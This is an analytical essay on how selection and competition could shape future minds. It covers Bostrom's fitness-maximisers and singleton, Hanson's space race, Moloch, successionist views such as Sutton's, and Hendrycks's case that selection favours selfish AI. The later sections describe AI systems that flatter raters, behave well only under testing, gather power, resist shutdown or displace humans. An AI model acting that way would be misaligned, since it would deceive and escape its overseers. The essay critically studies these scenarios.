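Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for minds that keep consciousness and the activities that make life worth living, even at a cost in efficiency. Their competitors are fitness-maximisers, or maximisers for short. An invented example shows how small an advantage the maximisers need. Eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and get 2% richer each year, because they spend part of their income on living well. Maximisers start with 1% and get 3% richer each year. After *t* years, the ratio of the maximisers' wealth to the eudaemonic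 agents' wealth is

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

The two groups are equally rich when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. After about 942 years the ratio is 99, and the maximisers own 99% of the wealth. If software minds' wealth grew at these rates per day instead of per year, the groups would be equally rich in under sixteen months.

According to Bostrom, one type of agent can outcompete another either by taking its resources until it dies out or by leaving it with a shrinking share of the total. In the example, the eudaemonic agents only lose share, and by year 471 they are about 11,000 times as rich as when they started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue might mind less. But an economy that runs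 on limited matter and energy can't keep growing like this, and once total wealth stops growing, eudaemonic agents whose share fell from 99% to 1% would lose almost everything they had.

The arithmetic also assumes that the maximisers keep their advantage for centuries. Bostrom doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be or how long it would last, so his argument gives the direction of the change but not its speed.

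### Changing which minds succeed

One remedy would be to prevent maximisers from appearing. Bostrom thinks that advanced civilisations could eliminate random copying errors, for example by checking each upload's copy against the original before running it. But new types can arise in other ways. Modules from different minds may behave unexpectedly when combined, and minds change as they learn, mature and enhance themselves. A society would have to ban experimentation and stop developing to rule out every such change, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself.

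He also assumed that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. One reader, Sebastian Hagen, whom Wilson quotes, said that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Keeping such people rare would delay the problem but not solve it. If maximisers started with a billionth of all wealth instead of a hundredth, they would still own half of it after about 2,124 years. Bostrom would therefore use prevention only in clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

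Bostrom's main remedy is to change the *fitness function*, the conditions that determine which types multiply. Laws and customs already do this. For example, a talent for theft is less useful where the police are good. He rejects the complaint that he wants to help the weak, because how a society is set up partly defines who counts as strong.

The crudest method would be to ban outsourcing, which would be expensive because outsourcing is assumed to be the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax it and to subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns. In the example, a levy that takes a third of the maximisers' yearly gains cuts their growth from 3% to 2%, and the shares stop changing.

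The levy can also make eudaemonic agents better off than a ban would. If each group owns half of all wealth and the government transfers a sixth of the maximisers' gains to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows at 2.5% a year. Under a ban, the eudaemonic agents' wealth would grow at 2%. Bostrom wants to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and robots that own property but feel nothing might raise that total. He therefore does not want to eliminate every mind that lacks what we value.

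A levy works only if officials can tell maximisers from eudaemonic agents. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for the two, but he gives no test for consciousness, and maximisers would have a strong incentive to pass as eudaemonic.

### Why not leave it to the market?

People who value eudaemonic lives could spend their own money on them, just as people today divide their money between enjoyment now and investment. Bostrom gives three reasons why this would not be enough.

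The first is theft. Maximisers might seize property in a coup or in many small raids, or they might influence governments to pass laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even if policing prevented all theft, maximisers could still claim the resources of space, which nobody owns yet.

Values may also drift as eudaemonic agents change their preferences or have offspring who don't share them. If one in a thousand became a maximiser each year and none turned back, their share of the population would halve in about 693 years, even if both groups grew at the same rate.

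The last reason is free riding. A million people may want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference. So they all spend their money on other things and get a result that none of them wanted.

Free riding seems the weakest of the three. It applies to people paying for a future they won't see, but uploads don't age and could keep backup copies, so they would have a personal stake in it. Theft is the most serious, because a eudaemonic agent can't guard against it just by being prudent with money.

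### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would succeed

Suppose that one country adopts the levy and a rival does not. The shares inside the first country stay fixed, but its economy now grows at 2% a year while the rival, a country of untaxed maximisers, grows at 3%. By the earlier calculation, even a rival that starts with only a hundredth of the first country's wealth catches up in less than five centuries. The levy stops selection among agents within the country but not selection among states. The restrained country must either shrink relative to its rival or repeal the levy, and if its leaders see this coming, they may repeal it long before anyone overtakes them.

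Bostrom concludes that only a power with no outside competitors could keep up such a policy. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) had made the same point on a mailing list, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without "a unified control over the universe". Their agreement isn't independent evidence, since Bostrom thanks Hanson for comments on his paper.

The argument shows that a restrained country would lose influence, but it is less convincing that the country would disappear. A country with 1% of the world's wealth can survive indefinitely if defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, and Bostrom accepts that strict property rights might let eudaemonic agents keep what they already own. A country acting alone might preserve a good way of life within its borders, but not in the world at large.

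Bostrom himself raises another difficulty. If agents went to war over resources, they would probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic agents and maximisers. Coalitions would compete for members of both types. Advanced minds might also be able to prove that they had joined for good, perhaps by letting others scan their motives and fix them in place. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning coalition on favourable terms would then be safe forever, however inefficient they were, whereas a less efficient plant might die out when competing for the same ground. Bostrom replies that the winning coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, and that it would be better to create one without fighting a war first.

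Bostrom's reply depends on his broad definition of a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. It could leave its inhabitants largely alone and allow experiments, as long as it could step in when one went wrong. This breadth makes his conclusion less alarming but also less informative, because if any lasting arrangement that restrains competition everywhere counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can do so is nearly true by definition. The substantive claim is that restraint has to cover every serious competitor, and his argument supports that fairly well. He left open what people should do now, and warned that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent.

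### A race for unclaimed space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) had already modelled competition with no authority to restrain it. He wanted to know what astronomers should expect to see if another civilisation had spread through space. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Colonists want different things. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

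At the front of the wave there are no rivals to land among. The average number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the amount of resources the colony has for making seeds at launch, *C* is the amount needed to make one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Suppose that colonists wait until they can make 1,000 seeds and that one in 500 survives. Then *G* is 2, so their line grows. But colonists who leave as soon as they can make 500 seeds still replace themselves, and they reach the next oasis sooner. Over many generations, the front comes to consist of colonists who leave so early that *G* is 1, meaning that on average one seed from each colony survives.

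Colonists at the front must therefore devote all their resources to speed and survival. They will devote a large share of those resources to tougher seeds, for example. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger at every point along the way raises that to one in a million. Hanson expected colonists who fell behind to hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, provided they kept their ancestors' preferences. He compared the wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

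Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that control would have to begin before space colonists scatter, so the outcome depends on how well people coordinate by then. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows, it can no longer catch colonists who left fast enough. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. He thought frontier colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives, so his forecast is less bleak than Bostrom's scenarios.

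Wei Dai raised one of several objections to the model while Hanson was still working on it. Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but admitted that someone would have to model the question.

*Space races* argues that the effect of selection depends on the number of generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act. If colonists could cross huge distances in one trip, there would be few generations. The type with a 10% advantage that took 49 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half would have reached only 1.6% after five.

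Another weakness is that selection acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. Colonists who want a universe full of happy lives could race as hard as anyone until no empty oases remained within reach, and then start creating those lives. Carrying the plan would add little to the weight of a seed. The race would end because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. Similarly, in the growth example, eudaemonic agents could save enough to grow at 3% a year, and their share would stay at 99% for as long as they did so.

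The plan would work only if every later generation kept to it and colonists could defend what they had claimed. Bostrom thought a singleton could build obedience to its basic laws into every colonist it sent out, and the same method might preserve a promise to stop racing. Hanson assumed in 2008 that defending a settled oasis would take far fewer resources than invading it. If both are right, patient colonists might keep much of space for good lives without a singleton. The plan suits uploads in a crowded economy less well, because they would have to give up what they value for as long as their rivals kept competing.

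### Competition among firms and states

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument to every kind of competition in an essay called *Meditations on Moloch*. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for whatever makes people keep up a system that all of them hate. In one of his examples, rats on an island have plenty of food and time to make art, but their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then survive slightly more often, and after enough generations there are no artists left. Similarly, he argued, a clothing manufacturer who wants to pay better wages can't if rivals would undercut him. In general, when competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who refuse lose out, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, the thing they valued is gone and nobody has an edge.

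The essay uses one name for two processes. Among the rats, one type replaces another, as in Bostrom's scenarios. In an arms race, the same two countries may survive throughout, responding to each other's weapons. Their leaders can see that both would be better off with fewer missiles, and they can negotiate. The artistic rats gain nothing by changing their minds, because giving up art is the outcome they want to avoid.

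Alexander asked why life is still often good, and named four things that hold competition back. Spare resources leave room for some waste. Physical limits also slow competition, since even the most zealous sect can't have children faster than human biology allows. Businesses and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters to win. The fourth is coordination, through governments, customs, professions and friendships. He expected technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee grower has to offer wages that pickers will accept, but only until a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. That leaves coordination, which is also Bostrom's conclusion.

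One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that his conclusion changes if they are only 95% selfish. As an invented example, suppose a thousand fish farms share a lake. A filter costs its owner $40 a month and makes the water cleaner, which is worth $1 a month to each farm. A completely selfish owner wouldn't pay $40 to gain $1, so no one installs a filter, although each filter would produce $1,000 a month in benefits. But if owners value a gain to another farm at 5% of a gain to their own, a filter is worth $1 + 999 × $0.05, or about $51 a month, to its owner, and everyone installs one.

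A little kindness is enough to make owners buy the filter here because it is cheap and helps many farms. At a price of 60, nobody would buy it. The kindness also has to last, but a farm without a filter gets the same clean water and keeps an extra 40 a month. If farms expand by reinvesting their profits, the selfish owners will gradually take over the lake. A fine of 40 a month would remove their advantage, unless they could move to a lake without one.

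## The view that selection should run on or that successors should inherit

Bostrom's levy on fitness-maximisers requires someone to decide which kinds of mind ought to multiply. Some writers trust nobody with that decision and would leave it to competition. Others believe that evolution already leads to good outcomes, or that the beings who replace us will be our descendants and deserve the goodwill we show our children. A few technologists add that AI will take over no matter what anyone does, and that people should be glad. The same person often holds several of these beliefs, but each needs its own argument. Most of these arguments don't depend on the assumption that whatever wins must be better.

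### Competition as a way of finding things out

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to prefer competition to planning. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he argued that planners can't pick the best products and methods in advance, because nobody knows what they are until rivals have tried them. The same may be true of minds. People in 1700 could not have listed the arts and occupations their descendants would value, and an authority that taxed some kinds of mind and subsidised others might rule out something better than it could imagine.

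AI research offers an example on a smaller scale. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he restated the "bitter lesson" he draws from the history of his field. Researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, he said, when they should work on methods such as search and learning, which improve with more computing power. He felt vindicated when AlphaZero learned Go without studying human games.

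But the rules of Go already defined winning. In Hayek's markets, customers and laws largely determine what counts as success. If minds copied themselves and nobody set the rules, competition would favor whatever leaves the most copies, and Hayek's argument gives no reason to expect that to be good. The argument does give Bostrom's authority a reason to interfere rarely and allow experiments.

Blind competition is also a slow way to search. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, points out that people took a few thousand years to discover how to fly, while dinosaurs and birds took many millions. Evolution eliminates a faulty design only after producing an animal that dies from it, but we can imagine the design and drop it, so our hypotheses "die in our stead", as the philosopher Karl Popper put it.

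### What the record of progress is worth

Optimists can also point to the results so far. Evolution started with unconscious cells and produced creatures with language and reason, and over the past few centuries people have become far richer and longer-lived. Bostrom calls the view that this record is a good reason to expect more of the same "Panglossian", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

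His first reply is that observers would look back on a successful past even if such success were rare. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before any creature could wonder about its origins. Observers on the remaining planets would still see an unbroken run of success behind them, just as we do. Compare this gloomy theory, on which 0.1% of planets where life began produce observers, with a hopeful one on which 90% do. If a visitor picked one of these planets at random, finding observers there would be 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 times as probable on the hopeful theory. But we did not pick Earth at random, and every observer is certain to find a successful past. As long as the universe has enough planets for some observers to exist on either theory, the ratio is therefore 1, and the record gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

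Some philosophers reject the last step. They hold that a person should treat her own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If both theories assume the same number of living planets, the hopeful one implies 900 times as many planets with observers, which restores the original ratio of 900 to 1. Bostrom has argued elsewhere against this rule, because anyone who followed it would be almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers. The dispute remains open, and optimists who rely on life's long record have to take a side.

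Stewart recounts a different reason for caution, from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Life began about as simple as it could be. Even if lineages were as likely to become simpler as more complex, the simplest could not become any simpler, so average and maximum complexity would both rise over time without selection favouring complexity. Bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and still thrive.

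Neither objection applies to the last few centuries, since people could easily have survived to observe stagnation instead. Bostrom's second reply, which does apply to them, is that even a trend that was nearly inevitable until now may stop. He thinks rising incomes, for instance, have depended on slow human reproduction, and minds that copy themselves at will would remove that condition.

### A direction toward wider cooperation

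John Stewart, who works with an evolution research group in Brussels, accepts much of Gould's case but thinks complexity is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that selection has increased the scale of cooperation. Molecular processes combined into simple cells, simple cells into complex ones, complex cells into bodies, and some animals into societies. Human kin groups later joined into bands, then tribes, kingdoms and nation states.

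At every step, cooperators had to deal with free riders, who take the benefits without contributing and so tend to leave more copies of themselves. Stewart attributes cooperation's survival to what he calls *management*, any process that can reward members who contribute and suppress those who don't. A company pays its productive employees and fires the idle ones. Insect societies have no manager, but inherited tendencies shared by all the members have the same effect. Once contributing benefits them, self-interested members contribute, and the group can outcompete individuals and worse-managed groups.

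If the pattern continues, the next step is a planetary organisation. Stewart does not expect selection to produce it, because earlier groups competed with other groups of their kind, whereas there can be only one global organisation at a time. People would have to build it deliberately, beginning with global governance that could prevent nuclear war and limit pollution. So Stewart, who believes that evolution has a direction, is much closer to Bostrom than to anyone who would let selection run.

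The two still disagree, because Bostrom would change the conditions of competition to protect the things people enjoy, while Stewart wants people to learn to enjoy different things. He argues that past evolution shaped people's present motives and that future evolution may require different ones. He denies that he is deriving values from facts. He says people already want humanity to survive and want their lives to contribute to something larger, and would use the study of evolution only to learn how. The inference is valid, but he states its premise very strongly, applying it to a humanity that wants survival "above all else". Many people want survival for the sake of things like friendship and music, and would see no point in giving those up to secure it.

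Stewart's theory raises a harder problem for him. He thinks managers come to serve their groups partly because groups with bad managers lose to other groups. A global organisation would have no rival to lose to, unless it met civilisations from other planets. He expects such civilisations to exist and thinks we haven't heard from them because they don't interfere with planets that have yet to unite, but we would also hear nothing if they didn't exist. He calls for limits on global governance so that it can't exploit people, but selection between groups, which enforced something like those limits at lower levels, would no longer do so.

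### Heirs who differ from us

Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec gave the succession argument its family imagery in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that for most of the history of life, genes carried almost everything that passed from one generation to the next. Humans also hand down a culture, and intelligent machines could carry all of it forward without genes. He expected people to live well off the machines' work for a while and then fade away as aged parents do. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember us in great detail.

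Moravec's argument depends on kinship, not on the claim that machines deserve the future because they would win it. Parents can be happy for children who surpass them and live in ways they don't understand, and he asks for the same generosity toward machines.

Generosity toward heirs makes sense only if the heirs can benefit from it. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers would descend from uploaded human beings by small steps and might keep excellent records of their ancestors, but none of them would be conscious. Parents can assume that their child is conscious, however strange its opinions turn out to be, but whether machine descendants would be conscious is an open question.

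Robin Hanson, whose model of space colonists describes competition at its harshest, has made a more sceptical version of the case since 2023. He argues on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that much of what people fear from AI is what they should expect from any descendants, given enough time. Biological descendants would also come to outnumber us, surpass us and hold values we would find repugnant, just as many of our ancestors would have found our values repugnant. Few people think those ancestors were entitled to stop us. Stopping our own descendants from changing would require controlling all of them, which Hanson thinks is more dangerous than letting them change.

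He also doubts that present values are worth fixing in place. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he compares cultures to firms. Firms with bad habits go bankrupt, so the survivors' habits stay fairly sound. Cultures used to be selected in a similar way, since there were thousands of them, they changed slowly, and famine, disease and war destroyed those that worked badly. Now a few huge cultures cover most of the world, they change quickly, and wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. Some of what we call moral progress may therefore be drift, like changes in a gene that selection no longer acts on. Hanson worries most about one symptom, low fertility.

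Hanson uses fitness here as a test of whether a culture can last. Someone can accept that test without thinking that every lasting culture is good, and his argument requires only the test. His argument is also a serious objection to a singleton, because a single worldwide order would have no rivals whose success could reveal its mistakes. But "let selection run" would be a misleading name for his view, because he thinks the danger is that selection among cultures has nearly stopped.

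The argument from drift is weaker for values than for habits. If, as Huxley argued, evolving by selection does not make a value right, then arriving by drift does not make it wrong. Opposition to slavery may be an accident of history and still be correct. Hanson's comparison of AI with our descendants also ignores a difference in timing. Our great-great-grandchildren will replace us after we are dead, while AI systems might push aside people who are still alive. Those people can object without claiming any right to govern the distant future. Hanson expects property and law to protect them, but this works only as long as the AI systems have reason to obey the law.

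### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton has argued publicly for succession since at least 2023, when he gave a talk called "AI Succession". In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps. First, no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop when machines reach the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech from the same month in which Sutton gave much the same premises.

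Sutton's conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, so it would hold even if people improved their own minds and stayed in charge. If succession means AI taking over from humans, the first and last steps of his argument are too weak to establish it. Governments could prevent that by agreeing not to build certain machines, as rival states have sometimes agreed not to build certain weapons, even if they still disagreed about how to run the world. Power also doesn't always go to the most intelligent. The cleverest people in a country seldom govern it, and he told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. These examples are a poor guide to a gap in intelligence as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, so the argument is a good reason to take succession seriously, though it doesn't prove that succession is inevitable.

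Bostrom would accept much of this. He too thinks that without a single authority, competition will decide who inherits the future, but he concludes that people may need such an authority. Sutton assumes there is none and opposes creating one.

### Replicated beings and designed ones

Sutton also told Patel that humans, other animals and plants are all replicators, and that the universe is now passing from an age of replication to an age of design. He calls a thing replicated if we can make more of it without understanding it, as people have children without knowing how a child's intelligence works. The makers of a designed thing understand how it works, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. He said that in future AIs might design other AIs, and there might be no replication at all. He counts the age of design as the last of four great stages, after dust, stars and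 planets with life.

If he is right, the problem of blind selection might disappear along with the replicators. But people can still copy what they design. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that digital agents will be easy to copy, and that instead of training each new one from scratch, people will copy an existing agent and let it go on learning. Such agents would vary, pass on what they had learned and differ in how often people copied them. They would therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and replication could be much faster in an age of design.

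Sutton's own research also makes it doubtful that people will understand what they have designed. He wants agents that learn continually from experience and form their own concepts because, as he said in the same podcast, no one can say in advance what the right concepts are. Such an agent's designers would know its learning rule but not necessarily what it had come to want. Knowing the rule is an advance over ordinary parenthood, but a smaller one than his contrast implies.

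### Whether people should welcome successors

Although Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, he told Patel that it could have good or bad outcomes, and then gave reasons to think positively about it. He said that building a mind would complete a very old human effort to understand ourselves. He considers the current situation "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes the world as it is. He also thinks it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as alien.

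Patel answered that kinship would not settle the matter, since Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a coming generation of them. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask which kind of change was coming. He suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat children. They don't plan a child's career, but they try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone could agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people manage to educate their children anyway. Sutton accepted the comparison in part and added that any change ought to be voluntary. This is a considerable concession, because a succession that most people opposed could be voluntary only if they were able to refuse it.

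At other times Sutton has objected to control more strongly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a Toronto event that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that parents would not want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. If AI systems can suffer or have projects of their own, this is a strong objection to enslaving them. But it is no reason to create them, and it does not entitle them to rule, just as a child's rights do not entitle it to its parents' house while they are living there.

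Asked in the same article whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Bostrom shares that view, but it does not answer the question, because people who object to extinction are rarely concerned about DNA. Sutton sounded milder in the 2026 podcast. When an interviewer suggested that success would make humans irrelevant, he said he didn't think that was true at all and expected the world to become more exciting for them.

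Sutton most consistently opposes central control. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that in a June 2025 lecture in Singapore he called AI an "unalloyed good" and said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, which he expects to become authoritarian or to stifle cooperation. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, recommends "decentralized cooperation" for AIs and people alike. He does not infer value from fitness in any of this, and one can share his fear of authoritarian control without wanting a successor.

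When asked in Singapore about AI's dangers, Sutton said that people should change the world in which AIs live so that AIs find it rational to cooperate. Bostrom's proposal to change which types prosper is nearly the same. Either way, someone has to make sure that cheats don't benefit from cheating. Small groups can often do this by refusing to deal with cheats, but refusing doesn't stop a cheat powerful enough to take what it wants. In Stewart's terms, Sutton wants the results of management with as little management as possible.

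### From fitness to value

In some of his remarks, Sutton comes close to saying that the winners deserve to win. According to Slashdot, he asked why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. Bostrom had already answered this line of thought. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory would not be a good thing. He thought few people would openly defend the inference from fitness to merit, but that it survives in vaguer forms, such as deference to a natural order.

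A successionist can correctly answer that a superintelligent machine is nothing like a germ, but this changes the argument. The machine's claim to inherit would now rest on its intelligence or inner life, so the machine would be just as valuable if it lost. And if intelligence is what counts, Bostrom's society of brilliant modules with no one conscious in it would have to count as a triumph.

The effective accelerationists, a movement that began online in 2022, appeal to physics instead. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, at first wrote under the name "Beff Jezos". The movement's early statement of principles draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy may tend to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. On this basis, the accelerationists describe life, markets and technology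 as stages of one process that captures usable energy on ever larger scales. They urge people to speed up this process and say they have no special loyalty to biological minds.

England's proposal is still a hypothesis about how matter behaves under certain conditions. The second law of thermodynamics, which is not in doubt, is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. It doesn't imply that intelligence will spread or that faster dissipation is better. If the rate of dissipating energy were the measure of value, burning wood would be worth more per kilogram than a living person. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or roughly 1.4 watts per kilogram, while a kilogram of dry wood that burns up in an hour gives off more than 4,000 watts.

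Accelerationists can argue, without appealing to physics, that abundant energy lets more minds live better lives. This is a reasonable argument for growth, but the value lies in those lives, so the argument supports growth only where minds capable of good lives benefit. Their other main argument, that open competition corrects mistakes better than regulators do, is Hayek's and doesn't depend on thermodynamics either.

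Such ideas have reached influential people. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Journal* that the few people with such beliefs hold very influential positions. Page's phrase makes two claims that need separate support, since a step can be natural without being desirable.

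The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella separates the two views. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", which he defines, in a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the former congressman Brad Carson disagreed at one of Faggella's symposiums, saying he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella doesn't consider every successor worthy, and he discussed with the writer Robert Wright (2026) which kinds of succession to avoid. But to avoid them, people must be able to recognize an unworthy successor and stop others from building it, which requires some of the control that Sutton wants people to give up.

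## The view that AI systems are becoming replicators that compete with people

Sutton expects machines to succeed us and thinks people can be glad of it. Samuel Butler expected the same thing in 1863 but wanted to prevent it. He was farming sheep in New Zealand when a Christchurch newspaper printed his pseudonymous letter "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals ever had, and that people were creating their own successors by making machines more powerful and better at regulating themselves. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called for a war to destroy every machine while there was still time.

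It is hard to tell how seriously Samuel Butler meant this, but he saw the obvious objection that machines don't reproduce. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered that red clover can't reproduce without bees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. If people keep building more of the machines that serve them best, they help machines reproduce as bees help clover.

Susan Blackmore gave the idea its modern form in 2008, when she argued that a third replicator was emerging after genes and memes. She called its units "temes", short for technological memes. Temes are digital information that machines copy, vary and select on their own. On her account, information is still an ordinary meme if people do the selecting, so a new replicator exists only once machines do that too.

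### Applying the conditions for selection to AI

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks makes the fullest argument that selection will turn AI against people in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

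Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because a group of different systems usually makes fewer errors than any one of them. They will also resemble their predecessors. Developers often build a new system by modifying an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. People will also adopt and imitate some systems more than others. He compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and its maker, Microsoft, now offers a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

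AI systems probably meet these conditions, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks himself lists car designs, languages, musical genres and political parties. He explains that a car design is not an agent, and that a political party can't exist without people. His argument therefore depends less on selection itself than on AI systems being agents that could take over people's work and eventually manage without them.

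Hendrycks says that once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, come in many varieties and face strong competition. But he also has to show which traits will spread, since strong selection for honesty would make AI systems more honest.

### Why firms and armies might hand over control

Part of his answer is that competitors will hand more and more decisions to AI systems. He imagines a future company whose staff at first check everything an AI system does. After a year without corrections, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. It then gives the system vaguer goals, such as finding new ways to make money, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep people in charge work more slowly and lose customers, so the companies that hand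 over control survive, even though nobody in the story wants machines to run the economy.

Companies also set limits on what their systems may do. Hendrycks contrasts a system told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that helps it, so he expects it to do better.

However, whether breaking the law is profitable depends on the penalties. Suppose an offence earns a company $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A $5 million fine costs $500,000 per offence on average, so offending is profitable. A $20 million fine costs $2 million on average, so the law-abiding system does better. Selection would favour lawbreakers only where enforcement is too weak, which may well happen if AI systems become good at hiding what they do.

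Generals face a harsher version of the companies' choice. In Hendrycks's example, a country at war estimates that giving its AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat, because the enemy has already done it. If losing control would do harm *L* and defeat would do harm *D*, then delegating looks better whenever

0.1 × *L* < *D*

Leaders will accept a 10% risk of losing control unless they think that would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Many leaders regard defeat as the end of their nation, so they might not think anything could be that much worse. If both countries delegate and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither gains an advantage. The example explains why sensible people might do something disastrous, but it doesn't involve selfish machines,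 and weapons that malfunctioned at random would create the same dilemma.

Hendrycks also describes how developers repeatedly accepted less transparent AI systems because the new methods worked better. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could inspect its rules. AlphaZero later learned to play better by practising against itself, but nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had neither intended nor predicted. This history is good evidence that competition shapes AI in ways that make it somewhat less safe, but weaker evidence that harmful behaviour spreads, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what people want.

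### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in roughly the same sense as Dawkins, except that a system's information spreads instead of its genes. He writes that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of human beings. He also counts a system as selfish if it is generous to other AI systems but not to people.

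Such a broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend, but the premise then supports a weaker conclusion. Power looms were selfish in this sense because they spread by putting hand weavers out of work, yet they also made cloth much cheaper. Hendrycks's warning of catastrophe depends on the narrower claim that selection will favour systems that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off.

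He describes several ways selection could lead to harm. People who rate a system's answers can reward only what seems true to them, so a system that agrees with their mistakes may score better than one that corrects them. If a company can easily switch off one system but depends on another for its daily operations, the second will probably last longer. A system could also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software reduced emissions only during inspections. All of these are plausible, but in each case people either fail to notice the bad behaviour or notice it too late to act, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for expecting those failures.

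Hendrycks considers whether the processes that made animals cooperative might make AI systems kind to people. Animals often help those who can repay them, but people may eventually have little to offer. Animals also help their kin. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a tendency to help relatives spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*

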